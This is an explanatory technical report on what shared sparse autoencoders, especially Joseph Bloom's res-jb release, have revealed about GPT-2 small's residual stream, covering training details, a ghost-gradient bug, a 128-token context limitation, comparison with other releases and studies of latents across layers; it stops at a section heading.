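# What shared sparse autoencoders have shown about GPT-2 small

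## GPT-2 small, its residual stream and sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in early 2019. It predicts what comes next in a stretch of English text. It is tiny and not very capable by 2026 standards, but researchers who study the insides of language models still use it because it runs on a laptop and so many others have already worked on it. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, lists about ten million downloads a month.

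A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network used to study a model like GPT-2 small. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom published twelve sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small in the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and many later papers have used these same autoencoders to study the model.

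### The model and its residual stream

GPT-2 small works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It takes in at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Its training data was about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia. At each position in a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

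Between the input and the logits there are 12 layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts: 12 attention heads that work in parallel, and after them a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Leaving out a rescaling step before each read, the update is

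$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{j=1}^{12} h_j(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + m(x),$$

where $h_j$ is the output of head $j$ and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into logits.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. Only attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes how much weight the current position should give to each earlier one, then adds a linear function of what it read at those positions to the current stream. Separate matrices determine which positions a head reads from and what it copies. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small it has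 3,072 neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream's 768 numbers, passes the result through a nonlinear function and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. The 12 layers have 36,864 neurons in total, all reading from and writing to the same 768 dimensions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers at first hoped to understand such a model neuron by neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way because it has no neurons. If you rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect the 300th of its 768 numbers to mean anything by itself.

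The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. According to the hypothesis, a model uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other direction that overlaps with it. Interference is low if most features are absent from most inputs, since overlapping features are then rarely active together.

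Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. So superposition happens in trained networks, at least toy ones, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real models.

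Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for the superposition hypothesis than they seem. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that features cannot have one neuron each if they outnumber the neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features.

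### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose the hypothesis holds for GPT-2 small. An activation vector is then a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, and the job is to recover the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the standard recipe as an encoder and a decoder,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

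which training adjusts to make the following loss small (some versions add an auxiliary term):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, which is active when its value is above zero. Each latent has a decoder direction, the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is scaled by the latent's activation and added to the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ is the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), so every active latent adds to the loss and the network learns to use few. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents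 and sets the others to zero, partly because the L1 penalty pulls all activations towards zero, including those that should be large. They also released their own set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take a stream with two dimensions instead of 768, and three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

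Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these directions, the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, the biases are zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. Each latent's activation is then the dot product of $x$ with the latent's direction, or zero if that product is negative.

| Features present | $x$ | Latent activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
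| feature 1 at 2, feature 2 at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| features 1 and 2, both at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.00 | 1.20 |

With one feature present, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. In the middle row, feature 2 is present, but its overlap with feature 1 cancels it exactly, so its latent stays at zero. The dictionary could rebuild $x$ exactly with activations of 2, 1 and 0, at a loss of only 0.30, but this encoder, a single linear map followed by a ReLU, does not find them. A real autoencoder learns its encoder weights separately, and directions in 768 dimensions can overlap far less than these do, so it would probably make milder errors of the same kind.

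### Measures

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the table it is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3, or about 1.3. Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, and papers usually report its mean square.

A small error can still matter if it affects information the model uses. Researchers therefore also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measure the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. GPT-2 small's loss is normally about 3.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 27. Some papers convert the result into a percentage of loss recovered, where zero percent is the loss with the activation removed. Gao and colleagues warn against this for the residual stream because removing the activation there raises the loss so much that even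 a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage.

Cosine similarity compares two directions without regard to their length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. It is −0.5 for any two of the toy directions. This report mainly uses it to decide whether a latent in one dictionary has a counterpart in another.

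Ablation means removing a component's contribution during a forward pass to see what changes. For a latent, one subtracts its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream. For an attention head, one can set the output to zero or replace it with its average over a set of reference texts. These two methods can give different results because later parts of the model may depend on the head's average output.

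### Latents and features

Latents are worth distinguishing from features, although many papers, including Bloom's post, call latents features. A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, so latents can be counted and listed. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, but its exact definition is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last without committing to it.

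The training loss rewards few active latents and a good reconstruction, but neither term measures how the model uses its activations. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data had exactly two underlying features, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents got a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. It therefore takes further evidence to tell whether a latent that is easy to interpret matches a feature of GPT-2 small or is just one of many ways of dividing up the activations that give a low loss.

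### A task with a known answer

There is an independent account of what GPT-2 small does on one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

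Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Working backwards from the logits, they replaced a head's output along a chosen path with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. The heads carry out a three-step procedure. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the next heads from attending to "John". Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Of the four other classes, previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a second route, negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, and backup name movers take over if the regular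 ones fail. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads still produce 87% of the logit difference. However, Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers largely unexamined, and a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is still a good account of which heads matter and roughly what information they pass along, and later studies of autoencoders use it as one.

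### Three tests of durable knowledge

Have studies using these shared dictionaries produced durable knowledge of GPT-2 small, or separate observations? A result may be durable if it recurs with another dictionary or training run, holds up when researchers intervene on the model, and later work relies on it.

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, so two trained on the same model may not learn the same latents. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2 small from different starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found matches for only 30% of latents in a dictionary of 131,000 on a much larger model, Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features,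 Reproducible Subspaces*, compared training runs across several models and found that unstable latents do little individually but reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs, so a latent that fails to recur is not necessarily noise.

Intervention matters because people can easily find plausible descriptions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on another model, BERT, in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They saw a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and in 82% for random directions. Ablation is a stricter test because it measures whether the model's output depends on the direction. However, a null result does not prove that the ablated part is unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated.

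Later work relies on a result, rather than merely cites it, if the work would have gone wrong had the result been false. Wang and colleagues tried to use their own circuit in this way. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect (0.4%). They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

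*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a striking result that failed such tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and used Bloom's layer-8 dictionary to find latents that were more active when the model got the answer wrong. Accuracy was 79.7%, which is compatible with the 99.3% above because here an answer counted as right only if the model actually produced the correct name. Latent 17,491, automatically labelled "cryptographic keys", stood out. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed 42 of those 45 prompts. Ablating the latent changed accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, which gives no evidence that the model fails because it confuses two kinds of key. The latent may still contribute to the failures, because nine others separated failures from successes nearly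 as well and could carry the same information. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew new prompts with five random seeds and kept the same dictionary, latent 17,491 ranked first only once. The failures on "the keys" recurred every time, at rates between 75.0% and 93.3%, and can be found by counting wrong answers without using the dictionary.

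## The released dictionaries and how they were trained

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found latent 17,491 in a dictionary that Bloom trained and released under the name res-jb. Anyone can load the same weights and examine the same latent, but any quirk of Bloom's training run can also show up in every paper that uses his dictionaries.

### How Bloom trained res-jb

Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. He explains in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that he chose the residual stream because it holds the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. He thought dictionaries for every layer might help researchers study how later features build on earlier ones.

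Each of the 12 autoencoders reads the stream just before one layer. The one for layer 0 therefore reads only the token and position embeddings, and none reads the stream after the last layer. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents, 32 times the stream's width of 768. Bloom used a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty with a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.00008 and a learning rate of 0.0004. He trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, in contexts of 128 tokens, an eighth of the model's maximum. In the documentation of his training code, *MATS SAE Training*, Bloom writes that longer contexts seem better in theory but that 128-token contexts take less compute.

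Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so a batch taken from a single text would be a poor sample. Bloom kept the activations of about 500,000 tokens in a buffer, drew batches from it, and refilled and reshuffled it whenever he had used half. He never trained on the same activation twice, because OpenWebText has far more tokens than he needed.

Training one res-jb dictionary took Bloom about three hours. A week earlier, a dictionary of 50,000 latents had taken him 20 hours and a billion tokens. Much of the extra time went on dead latents, which output zero on every token and so get no gradient to revive them. He had been resetting these latents three times during a run and waiting each time for the loss to settle. For res-jb, he raised the learning rate gradually at the start, which keeps more latents alive, and used ghost gradients to revive those that still died.

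Bloom also had to avoid dense latents, which are active on more than about 1% of tokens. They help reconstruction a great deal but are rarely interpretable. He found fewer of them when he initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

### How the dictionaries change with depth

The table below shows Bloom's published figures for eight of the 12 layers. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The last column is the model's cross-entropy loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations at that layer alone. Without any replacement, the loss is about 3.3.

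| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Live latents | Loss with reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

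The loss rises by at most 0.27, which one commenter already thought substantial.

L0 is almost six times as high at layer 9 as at layer 0. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that using the same penalty coefficient at every layer might have caused this. Activation vectors get longer with depth. If they grow by a factor $\alpha$, the squared error grows by $\alpha^2$ but the L1 penalty only by $\alpha$, so the penalty has less relative weight in later layers and training leaves more latents active.

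This argument works for the loss as papers usually write it, but perhaps not for Bloom's code, which rescales the squared error. One commenter on Bloom's post described the rescaling as division by the variance. That would cancel the $\alpha^2$ and give the penalty more weight in later layers, the opposite of what Lang suggested. Another commenter quoted the line of code, which divides by the length of the centred activation vector. With that formula, both terms grow by a factor of $\alpha$ and the balance stays the same. Lang's explanation also doesn't easily explain layer 10, where L0 drops although the sum of the latents' activations is still growing.

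At least part of the trend probably comes from the activations. Variance explained falls until layer 10, even though the later dictionaries use several times as many latents per token as the first one. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 small with autoencoders that have no L1 penalty and rescale every input to the same length. Their reconstructions also got worse with depth and improved again in the last two layers. In both sets of autoencoders, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions most at the end of the network, even though the reconstruction was better there.

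In his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* (2024), Bloom speculates that later activations contain more features and suggests training larger dictionaries for them. Consistent with this, about a fifth of the latents in the layer-0 dictionary are dead, while every latent from layer 6 onwards is in use. The fixed width of 24,576 latents may be larger than necessary for layer 0 and too small for layer 9. If later latents look broader or more mixed, the cause could therefore be the size of the dictionary as well as the model.

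### The ghost-gradient bug

Within a day of the release, someone told Bloom that his code for ghost gradients contained an error. Let $z$ be a latent's encoder output before the ReLU. For a dead latent, $z$ is negative on every token, where the ReLU is flat, so small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss. Ghost gradients add a second loss term that trains the dead latents to fit the part of the activation that the live ones missed. This term uses $\exp(z)$ instead of the ReLU because its slope is never zero.

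Bloom's code computed $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$, which is constant at $\exp(0) = 1$ for any negative $z$, so the extra term could not change a dead latent's encoder weights. Bloom then ran ablations and reported that the dictionaries were still quite good. He had missed the bug because he halved the size of the dictionaries at about the same time, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents, so the later layers had few. A corrected version left fewer latents dead. The main consequence for users of res-jb is wasted space, since about 4,900 of the 24,576 latents at layer 0 are dead.

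### A failed replication and its cause

A commenter who had trained dictionaries for Pythia, another family of small language models, tried to reproduce Bloom's table for layers 1 and 7. The commenter's L0 matched Bloom's, but the loss with reconstructed activations was far higher. The commenter thought the bug was equally likely to be their own or Bloom's. A loss that much higher would have meant that the dictionaries were missing a lot of what the model uses.

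Bloom recalculated the loss over more batches and got low values again. He and the commenter then considered padding tokens, the choice of text and the exact point in the model where the activations came from. Bloom thought the commenter's code handled the decoder bias differently, but he withdrew this explanation when the correction helped with only some of the dictionaries. Repeating the test on OpenWebText did not remove the discrepancy either.

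Logan Riggs, another researcher, found that the results differed because Bloom's evaluation cut every text to 128 tokens and the commenter's did not. After applying the same limit, the commenter reproduced Bloom's results. Reconstruction deteriorated sharply past 128 tokens, so Bloom's figures are correct for contexts of the length he trained on but do not apply to longer texts.

The most likely explanation is GPT-2 small's position embeddings. The model learned a separate one for each position, and Bloom's training data included only the first 128 of them. The commenter had also trained the Pythia dictionary on texts of up to 128 tokens, but it showed no such drop. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention heads instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. Another participant thought that either rotary embeddings or longer training texts would have prevented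 the problem. Bloom said he would try longer contexts.

Anyone using res-jb on ordinary documents should cut them to 128 tokens, because on longer passages the latents may reflect unfamiliar position vectors more than the text. Studies of indirect object identification don't need to do this, since their sentences are much shorter.

The exchange also turned up two smaller problems. Bloom had not subtracted the mean activation when he calculated variance explained, which slightly inflates the result, but the corrected figures for the two layers were very similar. Both he and the commenter had also averaged the squared error over the coordinates of the activation vector instead of summing it, which makes Bloom's errors 768 times smaller than under the usual definition. Variance explained is therefore a safer measure for comparing releases than mean squared error.

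### Addresses, dashboards and labels

Johnny Lin runs Neuronpedia, a website that began as a place for people to write explanations of individual neurons. Soon after Bloom's release, he uploaded about the first 3,000 latents of each layer. He did not know how to cite them, so he called the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", and people kept using the name. Neuronpedia later added the remaining latents. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) reported that the site had more than 600,000 latent pages by March 2024.

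Every dictionary on the site has an identifier made up of the model, the layer, a short description and the author. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB. Adding a number identifies a single latent, so the "cryptographic keys" latent is number 17,491 in GPT2-SMALL@8-RES-JB. Each latent has a page, or dashboard, showing the texts that activate it most, how often it is active, and the output tokens whose logits its decoder direction raises or lowers most. To build the dashboards, Neuronpedia ran the model on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens, so very rare latents may have few examples.

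Latent 14,492 at layer 0 is a typical case. According to Neuronpedia, it is active on 0.035% of tokens, or about one in 2,900. It raises logits most for three-digit number tokens such as 224, 225 and 233. Its automatic label from GPT-3.5 Turbo is "specific numerical values", and the one from GPT-4o mini is longer and mentions weights, counts and measures. A latent's address is permanent, but its label can change and depends on which language model wrote it.

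To produce a label, a language model reads texts in which the latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Lin and Bloom admitted that the early labels were "not currently amazing". Lin had already found a misleading label in an older OpenAI dictionary, which he describes in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (2024). The 20 strongest examples for one latent all contained "love", and GPT-4 labelled it accordingly. The latent stayed active when Lin replaced the word with "hate", but not when he replaced it with "like". Gao and colleagues describe a label that was too broad. The latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly on an automatic test. Neuronpedia therefore lets visitors test a latent on their own text, which is a better check than reading the label.

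The weights are just as easy to get through SAELens, a Python library by Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin that grew out of Bloom's training code. It loads a dictionary from a release name and an identifier, which for layer 8 of res-jb are "gpt2-small-res-jb" and "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre". If two papers give the same release name, identifier and latent number, they refer to the same encoder weights and decoder direction, so researchers can use one to check or contradict the other.

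Both papers would still depend on a single training run. Bloom suggested training many autoencoders on the same model and checking whether they agree.

### The other releases for GPT-2 small

Other groups published dictionaries for the same model before and after res-jb. OpenAI released a set in December 2023, trained on the MLP layers with about 64 million tokens, roughly a fifth of what Bloom used. According to OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, one version takes a layer's neuron activations as input and another takes the layer's output. When Lin searched the neuron version for words from a passage about the *Odyssey*, its latents matched the words better than single neurons did, but the matches got worse in later layers and were poor at layer 11.

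In March 2024 Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski released dictionaries for the combined output of each layer's attention heads. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They also trained a version whose loss penalizes changes to the activations in later layers, and a conventional one for comparison. They trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, so these dictionaries do not have res-jb's problem with longer texts.

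OpenAI released its second set in June 2024 with the paper by Gao and colleagues. It covers five sites in every layer. In July 2024 Bloom added dictionaries of several sizes for a single site, which let researchers see how broad latents split into narrower ones.

| Date | Release | Site | Latents per dictionary | Architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | MLP neurons or MLP output, all layers | 32,768 | L1 penalty |
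| February 2024 | res-jb (Bloom) | residual stream before each layer | 24,576 | ReLU, L1 penalty |
| March 2024 | Kissane and Krzyzanowski | combined attention-head output, all layers | 24,576 or 49,152 | ReLU, L1 penalty |
| May 2024 | Braun and colleagues | residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 | 46,080 | ReLU, L1 penalty; conventional and end-to-end training |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | MLP neurons, MLP output, attention output, residual stream after attention and after the MLP, all layers | 32,768 or 131,072 | TopK |
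| July 2024 | feature splitting (Bloom) | residual stream before layer 8 | up to 98,304 | ReLU, L1 penalty |

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists no newer sparse autoencoders. The only later additions, both from November 2026, are the model's own MLP neurons and a set called ICA Lens by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues.

### Why the numbers do not match across releases

OpenAI's TopK dictionaries are the obvious ones to compare with res-jb, since they too cover the residual stream at every layer, but they handle their input differently. For each activation vector $x$, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean $\bar{x}$ of its 768 numbers from every coordinate and rescale the result to length 1:

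$$x' = \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Before the reconstruction can go back into the model, one has to undo both steps. Res-jb takes the stream as it is, so the activation of a latent there also depends on how long the vector is. An activation of 5 in one set has no particular relation to an activation of 5 in the other.

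The rescaling matters most for the first token of a text. Its vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens in all but the earliest layers and the last. Without rescaling, a small relative error on that token can outweigh much larger relative errors elsewhere. Gao and colleagues thought reducing the first token's influence was one of the main effects of normalising.

They also trained on contexts of 64 tokens, half the length Bloom used. Given what happened to res-jb past 128 tokens, it would be unwise to rely on these dictionaries for long texts without testing them first.

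Res-jb and the OpenAI set read the residual stream at different points. Res-jb reads it before each layer ("hook_resid_pre" in the code), while OpenAI's set reads it after each layer ("hook_resid_post", according to Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res_post_128k-oai*). The stream after layer 7 is the same vector as the stream before layer 8, so layer 8 of res-jb corresponds to layer 7 of OpenAI's set. Comparing layer 8 in both sets means comparing the stream before and after a whole layer of attention heads and MLP neurons has added to it. OpenAI's set has no dictionary for the embeddings, which res-jb calls layer 0, and res-jb has none for the stream after layer 11. Gao and colleagues did most of their GPT-2 small experiments at what they call layer 8, three quarters of the way through the model, which would be layer 9 in res-jb. Braun and colleagues read the stream before the layer, as Bloom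 did, so their layer 6 is the same as his.

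## What reading the latents layer by layer shows

On a latent's dashboard, the example texts show what activates it, and the lists of logits show how it would affect the next-token prediction if later layers didn't alter that effect. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom highlighted a few latents that were easy to interpret. One at layer 2, which he called the "President" feature, raises the logits of presidents' first names. One at layer 5 is active over short stretches of text containing thanks or apologies, and one at layer 10 responds to violence and conflict.

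Bloom chose these three examples by hand, so their apparent progression with depth, from a word to a kind of remark to a topic, may not be typical of the layers. Another of his layer-2 examples responds to the letter "c" where the tokenizer has split it from the start of a word. Finding out what is typical of a layer requires a method that covers every latent.

### Sorting latents by the tokens they promote

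The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the model's output matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, did the same with decoder directions. For a latent with decoder direction $d_i$, they computed

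$$w_i = W_U\, d_i,$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result has one number for each token in the vocabulary. A dashboard lists only the most extreme ones, whereas Bloom and Lin looked at the shape of the whole distribution for every latent in the layer-8 dictionary. They measured its standard deviation, its skewness (positive if the longer tail is on the right) and its kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if the tails are thicker. Gurnee and colleagues had already sorted neurons in GPT-2 models this way.

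Most latents have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a few outliers, often related words. For latent 6,649, the top tokens have to do with statistics and the bottom ones have no clear theme. Bloom and Lin also found four less ordinary classes:

| Class | Shape of the distribution | Effect on the logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partition | wide, right-skewed, thin tails; two peaks in the clearest cases | raises about half the vocabulary and lowers the rest, depending on initial spaces and capitals |
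| Suppression | left-skewed, thin tails | lowers a set of tokens |
| Prediction | strongly right-skewed, medium width | raises a set such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
| Local context | narrow, very thick tails | raises a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |

Latent 4,467 shows why the full distribution is useful. Its function isn't obvious from its dashboard, but the distribution splits cleanly into tokens that start with a space, whose logits the latent lowers, and tokens that don't, whose logits it raises. Bloom and Lin doubted that there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition latents, set no exact thresholds, and did not count the latents in each class. Their study therefore shows that such latents exist at layer 8, but not how common they are.

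They also borrowed a test from genetics to check whether a latent promotes a given set of tokens. The test ranks the vocabulary by $w_i$ and goes down the list, adding to a running sum for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. The sum climbs early if the set is concentrated near the top. Among the 5,000 most skewed latents, latent 5,382 had the highest score for any set of verbs, and that set was verbs ending in "-ing". The apparent exceptions were tokens like "Viking" and "String", which the tagging software had mistaken for verbs.

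A high score can still lead to the wrong description. Latent 2,896 scored highly for boys' names, but the tokens it promotes most also include titles such as "Mr", and the tokens it suppresses most relate to women. It is often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin concluded that it relates to gender and is not a name latent.

The logit lens also leaves out the effects a latent has through later layers. Four layers follow the point where the layer-8 dictionary reads the stream, and a latent may matter mainly through what they do with it. *Query Lens* (2026) describes a method that includes these indirect effects. A second problem is that GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A direction that merely records the current word will therefore tend to raise that word's logit, even when the word is unlikely to come next.

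### Following latents from one layer to the next

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through all 12 res-jb dictionaries and compared each latent with every latent in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation between two latents' activations. They say a latent "passes through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95, "disappears" if it has no such match there, and "appears" if it has no such match in the previous layer.

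Some latents persist across several layers. One for "panic" continues from layer 0 through layer 5, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between each layer and the next. But more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream.

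This turnover may overstate how much the model changes. A person chose the 0.95 threshold by looking at pairs of latents with their GPT-3.5 labels and judging whether the two latents meant the same thing. Wrong labels make equivalent latents look different, which would push the threshold up. Bloom also trained each layer's dictionary separately, and even two dictionaries for the same layer would not match perfectly. Without a comparison of two such dictionaries, we can't tell how much of the turnover comes from GPT-2 small and how much from training the autoencoders.

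Balcells and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that a latent seems to disappear because the next dictionary fails to capture it. In that case, the latent's direction should show up in the next layer's reconstruction error. They found no sign of this. The information could still be spread over several latents in the next dictionary, and they mention splitting and merging as possibilities.

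Some chains seem to become more specialized. A layer-2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds to evidence in court. Other latents resemble logic gates. A layer-2 latent for Estonia is active almost only when two layer-1 latents are both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. An AND gate would also require the Estonia latent to be active whenever both of the others are, but the measure Balcells and colleagues used does not test that.

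### One dictionary for all layers

Training one dictionary on all layers together avoids having to match latents between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treated the activation vector after each layer as a separate training example, so the same latent can be active at any layer. They mostly studied the Pythia models but also trained such an autoencoder on GPT-2 small, with 49,152 latents, at most 32 of which can be active at a time.

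Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one layer or a few. The same latent might be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another. Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. They measured the spread across layers with the variance of the layer number. Over all tokens, the variance for a single latent was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, depending on the model. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all tokens. The plots for GPT-2 small look much like those for Pythia.

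This is hard to reconcile with the "panic" chain, where nearly the same latent recurs layer after layer. The shared dictionary doesn't seem to have learned a separate copy of each latent for each layer. If it had, many of its decoder directions would be nearly identical, but in GPT-2 small the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour is only 0.26. Lawson and colleagues think the representations drift as the model adds to the residual stream. The limit of 32 active latents may also contribute, since a persistent feature can drop out of the top 32 as others grow stronger.

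The shared dictionary also reconstructs GPT-2 small's activations less faithfully than res-jb does. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raises the model's loss by 0.76 on average, compared with at most 0.27 for res-jb. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ and res-jb uses more latents per token at most layers.

### Single-token latents and the break after layer 0

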